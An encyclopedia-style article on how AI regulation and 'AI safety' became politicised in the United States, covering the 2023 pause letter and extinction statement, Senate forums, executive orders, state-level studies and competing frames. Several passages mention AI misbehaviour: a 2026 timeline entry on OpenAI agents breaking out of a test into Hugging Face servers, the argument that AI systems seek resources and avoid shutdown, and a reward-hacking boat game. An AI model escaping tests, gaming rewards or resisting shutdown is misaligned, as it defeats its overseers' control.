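# The politicisation of AI regulation and of "AI safety"

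## What politicisation means, and how AI safety reached politics

The politicisation of artificial intelligence (AI) regulation means that voters, parties, donors and presidents now fight over rules for AI. Until about 2022, only a small circle of officials, researchers and companies discussed these rules. Politicisation began in earnest in 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and it has gone furthest in the United States. "AI safety" had been mainly the name of a research field, but it became a phrase that politicians campaign on or against.

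### Politicisation and its three measures

Much of the empirical work on politicisation concerns the European Union rather than technology. Scholars dispute the definition, but according to *Rethinking Politicisation* most studies of the EU rely on the same three indicators: salience, polarisation and the involvement of actors. Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they think about politics or decide how to vote. Researchers estimate it from newspaper coverage, party statements or parliamentary questions. Polarisation means that opinion moves towards opposed positions and fewer people remain neutral or indifferent. The involvement of actors expands when people and organisations who previously spent no time or money on the issue begin to do so.

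In *Reacting to the politicization of trade policy*, Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre use a shorter definition of politicisation, high salience combined with high contestation, which leaves out the number of actors. The longer definition is more useful for AI because so much of the change was the arrival of new actors, first trade unions, film studios and venture capitalists, and later campaign donors.

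Neither definition mentions political parties. An issue can be thoroughly politicised without partisan polarisation, which is the sorting of opinions by party. For example, a plan to build a bypass at the edge of a small town might bring people who have never read a planning notice to council meetings, set high-street shopkeepers against residents along the new route, and dominate local conversation for a year. Salience, division and the number of actors would all have increased, but people's votes in the last national election would still be a poor guide to their views on the road.

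### What "AI safety" covers

AI safety is work and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI. In the narrower sense, these harms are accidents, misuse and loss of control. An accident can happen, for example, when a driving system fails to recognise a pedestrian. Misuse includes using a model to help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

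Broader definitions of "AI safety" also include discrimination by biased systems, harm to children and job losses. Researchers who work on bias have long argued with those who work on catastrophe over which problem deserves attention, and politicians have been free to choose whichever definition suits them.

"Regulating AI" also covers a wide range of policies. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the possible rules for them range from light to very strict. Disclosure rules require a company to tell the government or the public what it is training and what its tests found. Testing rules require the company or an agency to try to make the model do harm before release, which is called red-teaming. Audits require outsiders to check the company's work. Liability rules let injured people sue, and AllSides' *Here's Where Republicans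 and Democrats Agree on Artificial Intelligence* listed a bill that would allow this among the points of agreement in 2023. Licensing forbids a company to build or release certain models without permission, and a halt forbids everyone to do so. When a survey reports that most of the public favours regulation, some respondents may therefore want a form filed with the Commerce Department while others want a worldwide ban.

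### The two statements of 2023

The public campaign started with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, but the letter gave no method of verification, as Fortune (2023) noted. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

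Future of Life Institute staff wrote the open letter after consulting experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to end AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures. Six months after the letter, there had been no pause. The letter's more lasting contribution was probably its political argument that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is a demand for more actors to be involved.

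On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a much shorter text, a single sentence of 22 words which held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another of the field's most cited scientists, and the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might help. The statement asked for no particular policy, which helps explain why the three executives could sign it when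 none of them is among the prominent names on the pause letter.

### Congress and the White House respond

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. With the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December 2023, all closed to the press and the public. Miller (2023) pieced together the guest lists and the disputes in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. More than 65 senators came to hear the opening panel, which included Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, though the senators could not ask questions. When Schumer asked the guests whether the government needed to play a part in regulating AI, they all raised their hands, but they disagreed about how it should do so. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to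 rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Later sessions covered topics including innovation, work, elections and copyright, and the guests disagreed more openly. The actors' union wanted a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, while the film studios' association worried about free speech. At the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", Schumer gave seventeen guests thirty seconds each to state their "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That suggests financial interest may have shaped their answers, but people who see no danger may also be more likely to invest. The three chief executives who had signed the extinction statement in May also had as large a financial interest as anybody.

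In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, and in September it obtained them from eight more. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a binding instruction to federal agencies. Its eight principles cover nearly every interpretation of AI safety: secure systems, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

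The strictest provisions concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to have the Commerce Department require developers to report their training runs, their protection of the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) and their red-teaming results. Until officials wrote a better definition, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report those too. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about eleven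 and a half days.

Biden's executive order on AI required disclosure and some testing, but it did not require a licence or halt any development. The reporting duties were not obviously partisan, but the order's passages on equity and collective bargaining were.

Because Congress had not legislated, a president could revoke the order at any time. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Days later, he ordered his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

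### Why observers called the issue bipartisan

Judging by the American press, AI had not become a partisan issue by the end of 2023. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the forums, which had 165 guests, as a rare case of bipartisan agreement. Young, one of the Republican hosts, said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government and the protection of workers. Mike Capps, a chief executive who attended the seventh forum, saw contention among the panellists but none among the senators. Democrats and Republicans also sponsored bills together. The Democrat Brian Schatz and the Republican John Kennedy, for example, proposed labels for AI-generated content.

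Some of this harmony came from the closed-door format, which Capps thought helped because no senator was performing for television. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, called private sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent. The agreement was also thin. Senators of both parties could support spending more easily than they could agree on what to forbid. In May 2024, the four hosts eventually produced a 31-page document (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few explicit guardrails in it and a recommendation to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation.

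The three measures give mixed results for 2023. Salience was rising from a low base. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Pew Research Center surveys found a marked increase in concern about AI among all groups between 2021 and 2023. However, people can worry about an issue without voting on it, so greater concern does not necessarily mean greater salience. Senators' attention was uneven, and apart from the hosts, only two attended any part of the doomsday forum.

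Democrats supported AI regulation more than Republicans did, but majorities of both parties wanted some government oversight. In a 2023 Ipsos survey, cited in Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government’s Role in Regulating AI*, 45% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the government to play a major role in overseeing AI. Including those who wanted a minor role, the figures were 93% and 84%. An early Fox News poll found that 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans thought federal regulation was important. In Morning Consult's *The AI Regulations Backed by Both Democrats and Republicans*, 57% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans supported heavy regulation. The sharp disagreements of 2023 were between scientists, investors and unions.

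The clearest change was the growth in the number of actors, though nearly all the newcomers to the forums were there by invitation. So AI was only partly politicised by the stricter definition at the end of 2023, and it was hardly partisan.

In the Fox News survey, Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats that the government could regulate AI competently. By 2025, with Trump in the White House, this had reversed, with 54% of Republicans trusting the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the two parties had by then become equally worried about AI in daily life. Opinions about who should regulate AI seem to have depended more on which party held the presidency than opinions about the technology did.

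### Turning points, 2022 to 2026

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a six-month pause.
- **May 2023:** Leading scientists and the heads of three AI laboratories sign the statement on extinction.
- **September to December 2023:** Schumer and his colleagues hold the Insight Forums.
- **October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
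- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **May 2024:** The four Senate hosts publish their roadmap.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill.
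- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** Trump sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government early access to frontier models.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, break out of a test and into the servers of the company Hugging Face.
- **September 2026:** A researcher's resignation from Anthropic sets off public warnings about human extinction.
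- **September 2026:** Twenty countries and the EU sign a declaration on human control of AI, without the United States or China.
- **September 2026:** Trump orders federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
- **November 2026:** Americans vote in the first congressional elections since donors formed super PACs, committees with no spending limit, to fight over AI rules.

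## How a new policy issue comes to divide parties

Several American states passed rules for AI before Congress took much interest, some by unanimous votes and others along party lines. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) used this early state record to explain how parties come to take opposing sides on a new issue. They concluded that early agreement on AI came from choices politicians and lobbyists made while the issue was new, rather than from anything in the technology.

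### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues describe four "partisan triggers", each of which can start a party conflict or, if politicians handle it carefully, prevent one.

- **Problem definitions:** Politicians can describe hiring software as a black box that nobody can inspect, or as a new source of racial discrimination. Legislators know their party's position on racial discrimination, but neither party has a traditional position on black boxes.
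- **Policy tools:** A duty to notify job applicants costs employers little. Formal regulation or a larger government staff revives an old argument about the size of government.
- **Stakeholders:** When civil rights groups testify for a bill and trade associations testify against it, legislators recognise the line-up and tend to take their usual places. Academics are harder to assign to a party. So are established industries that AI threatens, which may ask Republicans for regulation.
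- **Placement:** Political scientists call an established policy area, with its own lobbies and customary remedies, a policy subsystem. Criminal justice and insurance are examples. A bill that lands in one of these areas tends to inherit its quarrels.

Because AI affects so many policy areas, a bill's sponsors can often choose which one to present it under. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the area with the most favourable politics "subsystem shopping". In the better-known practice of venue shopping, campaigners choose between institutions such as courts and legislatures, whereas a sponsor shopping for a subsystem can stay in the same chamber and change only how the bill's subject is presented.

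### What state legislators thought

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

Some 96% of respondents supported careful management of AI, and 65% preferred to start regulating now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Partisan differences appeared on questions about the role of government and about policing and defence.

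| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer oversight without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: content recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30% | 18% |
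| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Another 8% of Republicans wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support more government expertise in AI, and they ranked private companies much higher among those worth listening to. Yet 45% of all respondents supported compulsory risk assessments for some AI products, with no significant difference between the parties.

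Jacobson and colleagues also looked for patterns in the answers to 12 of the questions. The main pattern, which accounted for about 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and had little to do with party. A weaker pattern, which accounted for 21%, was related to party.

The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the nine-point gap on privacy could easily be chance, though the 36-point gap on autonomous weapons is unlikely to be. Legislators who answer an email about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Still, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republicans were also consistently less supportive of regulation in surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, while the parties held more similar views about AI's effects.

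### From bill to vote in Idaho

In 2019, Idaho became the first state to legislate on AI in pretrial risk assessment, the use of software to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Jacobson and colleagues, the bill's sponsor, a Republican named Greg Chaney, originally wanted proof that the software was free of bias. His supporters told a House committee that the algorithms could introduce racial discrimination. One representative replied that no such bias existed. A spokesman for the state's criminal defence lawyers objected that the existing bail system was itself unfair and that the bill would block its reform for the sake of a theoretical problem.

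Chaney and his allies then changed their argument, stressing that nobody outside the companies could know how much weight the software gave to any factor. Jeff Clayton, who led a trade group of bail insurers and had helped to draft the bill, told the committee that transparency was the bill's most important part, whether or not anybody could solve racial bias. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The example moved the discussion from criminal justice towards the government's use of software in general, and it interested some legislators who had opposed the bill.

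The bill passed the committee narrowly. Chaney agreed to amend it, and legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The amended bill gave the public access to all documents about the tools, with no exception for trade secrets, and the legislature passed it unanimously.

The Idaho case fits the theory well, but it cannot show which change won the votes, because the sponsors redefined the problem and dropped the most demanding duty at the same time. Financial interest also offers a simpler explanation for part of the coalition, since bail insurers depend on defendants who need bail and risk assessment software threatens that business. Republicans dominated the legislature, so a unanimous vote on a Republican's bill is weaker evidence of bipartisan cooperation than it would be in an evenly divided chamber.

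### Illinois and Colorado

In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties voted to require employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied only on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment had no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans could accept notification because it implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards stronger rules.

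Colorado's votes are harder to explain by the policy tools in each law. A 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, without enforcement, and it passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 law on facial recognition was stricter, pausing new purchases by police and schools, but some Republicans supported it. In 2021, ten insurance associations testified or asked for changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took the other side, and no academics appeared. In 2022, six academics supported the bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and the police who would use the technology were divided. The 2022 bill also covered schools, which made it less purely about criminal justice. Any of these differences could explain why the votes differed, but there are too few cases to separate their effects.

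Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they missed bills that party conflict had blocked. Their data may therefore make early AI politics look more cooperative than it was. The data also end in 2022, before most legislators had used a chatbot.

### Roll calls and an experiment with email

Roll-call votes cover more legislators than the survey and record their actions rather than their stated views. For *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final roll calls on state AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Party unity, the tendency of each party's members to vote together, was low at first but grew faster on AI than on other subjects. By 2022 it was higher on the average AI bill than on the average bill overall.

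Parinandi and colleagues then separated bills that protect consumers from the rest, most of which promote economic development. They estimated that being a Republican lowered a legislator's probability of voting for a consumer protection bill from 99.8% to 84%. They found no clear party difference on the other bills. This supports the idea that a bill's content determines whether it divides the parties, although most Republicans still voted for the consumer protection bills that reached the floor. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, Parinandi said the study was already dated because its data end in 2022.

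Later state laws have mostly been mild. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, only 33 of 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 placed specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI. Those 33 came from 12 states, a few of them Republican.

An earlier experiment tested what gets legislators' attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Randomly chosen offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks, webinar sign-ups and attendance. Compared with the control group, expert information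 raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories worked better.

The emails also differed in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics. Both versions worked equally well, and Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this held regardless of party. So in late 2021, the ethics of AI did not yet put Republican legislators off. However, a click shows only curiosity, and legislators who clicked may still vote no.

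### Party cues, issue ownership and climate change

Few people have time to study every policy, so they often rely on elite cues, which are signals from a party leader or another trusted figure about which side to take. A cue can also work in reverse, when support from a disliked politician makes people suspicious of an idea. Legislators, too, take cues from their best-informed colleagues. In a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described a randomised experiment that showed this, in which he briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills.

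Cues become more predictable once a party has issue ownership, meaning the public habitually trusts it more than the other party on a subject. Neither party was yet the clear owner of AI in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans answered "about the same", compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration.

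Action on climate change also began with support from both parties. The Republican George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions, and the Senate approved it without a roll call. But in 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set binding limits while exempting developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Over the next decade Al Gore, a Democratic vice-president and then presidential candidate, became the best-known advocate of action, while fossil fuel companies and conservative groups campaigned against limits. Some Republicans, notably John McCain, still sponsored bills to cap emissions. But when the House passed such a bill in 2009 by 219 votes to 212, only eight Republicans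 voted for it.

As in Illinois, politicians agreed on a general aim and a mild measure, then divided when the measure became costly. But climate policy fell naturally within energy policy, where coal and oil states had strong interests to defend. AI does not fall within a comparable policy area, and AI companies' interests align less neatly with the places either party represents. That may leave more room for cooperation, although the parties in Congress divided over AI much faster than they did over climate.

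### Congress as a test of the theory

In 2024 the House had an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, who jointly endorsed 85 recommendations. Republican leaders did not renew the task force in the next Congress. By April 2026 Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, thought the debate had "become rapidly partisan", according to *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026).

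NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* is the fullest survey of members' positions. The journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members in June 2026 by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and fewer than 15% were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. Mathur invited members to correct her, and moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their staff objected. Her categories exaggerate the division over the technology itself, because she usually counted sponsors of safeguards as critics, even though a member can like AI and still want rules for it.

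Congress has largely behaved as the theory implies on policy tools. Most Republicans who replied to Mathur wanted light regulation, and most Democrats wanted more guardrails. But strict rules have not always divided the parties. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which targets publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. By September 2026, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. After the November elections, the law firm Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for requiring frontier model developers to have risk frameworks, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

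The definition of the problem helps to explain these exceptions. Republicans told NOTUS about competition with China and the energy supply, while Democrats talked about jobs, concentrated wealth and the cost of data centres. These are familiar party subjects, unlike the possibility that AI will match or exceed human abilities. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used AI models to collect and score members' public statements, found that few members took that possibility seriously and that those who did shared no common ideology.

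Jacobson and colleagues expected cooperation to become harder as vague risks began to feel concrete. In 2026, a concrete danger had the opposite effect for at least a few months. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that politicians on both sides floated proposals after several cyber incidents raised fears of losing control of frontier models. They did not agree on a remedy. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, described Democrats as generally favouring heavier regulation but found wide disagreement within both parties.

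The evidence on stakeholders is also mixed. Jacobson and colleagues expected better-organised lobbying by AI developers to leave less room for cooperation. Developers did organise, but their lobbying may have made the party division less complete. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that developers' campaign money affects members of Congress, and she presents it as one reason some Democrats avoid an openly anti-AI position.

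Party support for a measure affecting AI still depends a good deal on the policy area in which it is placed. In November 2026, tighter controls on AI chip exports, a national security question, attracted support from both parties (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Voting was more partisan on an energy permitting bill that critics attacked as a gift to data centres and fossil fuels. The bill reached the president with the votes of most Republicans and 46 House Democrats, but most Democrats opposed it (Common Dreams, *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'*, 2026). Congress has not settled where AI belongs. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

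The four triggers do not include the president. Seth Magaziner, a House Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress". Party loyalty would explain why Republican members followed him, but state politicians have been slower to follow. Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025. In a survey of 40 Ohio legislators three months later, 40% of the Republicans still wanted state regulation, while 28% preferred federal regulation, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

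Trump's influence also cannot explain similar divisions abroad. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments and found that, on AI and work, the mainstream and radical right supported unrestricted adoption. Left-wing parties were more critical but disagreed about the remedy, with the radical left most in favour of restrictions. Older beliefs about markets and the state probably pushed American politicians towards their present positions on AI before any president told them which side to take.

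## The competing descriptions of AI safety

The sponsors of Idaho's bill won over opponents partly by describing its subject differently. Politicians, companies and campaigners do the same with AI safety. Each uses a frame, a way of describing an issue that stresses some features and so favours some remedies. Most of the argument uses six frames, and many people combine several.

### Catastrophe and present harms

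Hinton, Bengio, the Future of Life Institute and some AI companies describe AI above all as a possible cause of catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could cause one by accident or on purpose, because AI reduces the skill they need. In 2022, for example, researchers showed that a system built to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

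The other route is for AI systems to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a slightly different goal. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources and to keep running, since it can achieve nothing once it is switched off. If such systems also learn to improve themselves, they may become far more capable than the people trying to correct them.

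Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a popular version of this argument in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In 2016, he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, wrote about a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled, hitting walls and catching fire, because it scored more points that way. Clark thinks training a chatbot to be helpful raises the same problem. He called modern AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and wanted the public to force companies to publish what they know about its dangers. Others who share his fear want licensing or a halt to development.

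Critics reply that people would have many chances to prevent such a disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice was simply not to build a malevolent, tamper-proof computer, and other sceptics point out that an AI would depend on humans for electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anybody could control a system much cleverer than people once it existed, but they accept that people can intervene before then. They regard the 2023 pause letter as an attempt to do so. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether companies and governments would stop in time.

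The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, starts from harms that AI already causes, including discriminatory and inaccurate decisions. It is equally concerned with corporate power. In 2023 AI companies presented themselves as worried about safety and in favour of regulation. Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential, but within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. Most official safety work has been voluntary, and companies helped to set the standards for it. The institute wants governments to enforce existing laws, pass new ones and reduce the industry's power.

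The best reply is that courts and regulators usually act after the harm. A court can still compensate a job applicant whom biased software rejected, but acting afterwards is too late when nobody can undo the harm, as with an engineered epidemic.

### National security and the race with China

British ministers, American officials of both parties and several AI companies describe AI as a matter of national security. Governments already control materials for biological and chemical weapons, and they hold secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that company testers lack. This case for government involvement does not depend on whether an AI could have goals of its own. People who describe AI this way favour government testing of new models, tighter security at laboratories and export controls. The description also appeals to politicians who dislike regulation, since few of them object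 to the state providing defence.

The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own, so armed forces that adopt them may create new threats. After Amodei compared exporting advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark in an interview why private companies should build AI at all if it resembles a nuclear weapon. Clark answered that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons at the same time, and that society has to decide how to govern the factory.

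People use the related frame of a race with China to argue both for and against regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's "AI czar", favours few domestic rules. He argues that creating an AI regulator would handicap the United States, because China would not accept the same constraints. If so, an authoritarian and less cautious rival would build the most powerful systems. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) uses the same rivalry to argue for stricter export controls. Amodei thought the real danger was filling Chinese data centres with American chips, and he named two Republican senators who agreed, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley.

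In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. His examples show that regulation does not necessarily make a country lose a race, though labelling burdens a developer much less than waiting for permission to release a model.

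### Free speech and red tape

Many Republicans suspect that "safety" is a polite name for censorship. In their view, a few companies in California decide how chatbots answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, and those companies' staff lean left. The best-known example is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse versions of America's founders. Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and withdrew the feature. These critics want politically neutral models, and the Trump administration has used federal purchasing to demand them.

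Amodei replied that no model is balanced in every answer, because developers do not fully control what models learn, and that anyone can pick out answers that make a model look biased. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model less biased than most. A more general objection is that officials who decide which answers count as neutral gain influence over speech.

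It is mainly investors, start-up founders and the Trump administration who describe AI safety as red tape, as Vice-President JD Vance did at the Paris summit in February 2025. Sacks called the idea of a federal regulator "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in long queues for testing and approval. Some Democrats also use the red-tape description, and eight Democratic members of Congress opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models, because they feared for the state's "innovation economy".

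The frame's strongest point is that detailed rules quickly become outdated. Even Amodei told KQED (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*) that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid for such a fast-moving field. People who use this frame prefer voluntary standards, or one light federal law in place of many state laws.

Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite rules on food safety, labour and liability, and that the public is better off with the rules. The comparison works against the claim that regulation kills competition, but it works less well against Sacks's worry about queues for official approval, since a restaurant does not need approval for each new dish.

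### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of the catastrophe frame think it does harm by drawing attention away from existing problems. The editors of *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru suspects that the diversion is deliberate, since some of the people who warn about AI also invest heavily in it.

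Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews. According to the critics, talk of extinction does four things:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies direct public attention to future risks.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

The critics conclude that these effects together distract from present harms.

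Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for any of the four claims. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Executives also dominate policy discussions in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually play risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and Biden's executive order covered both kinds of harm. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. Risto Uuk, one of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

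Newsom's record shows that politicians can deal with both kinds of harm, but not how much more they would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can make that comparison, at least for individual opinion. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

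Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and its impact if it happened.

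The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on each rating scale. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
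| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
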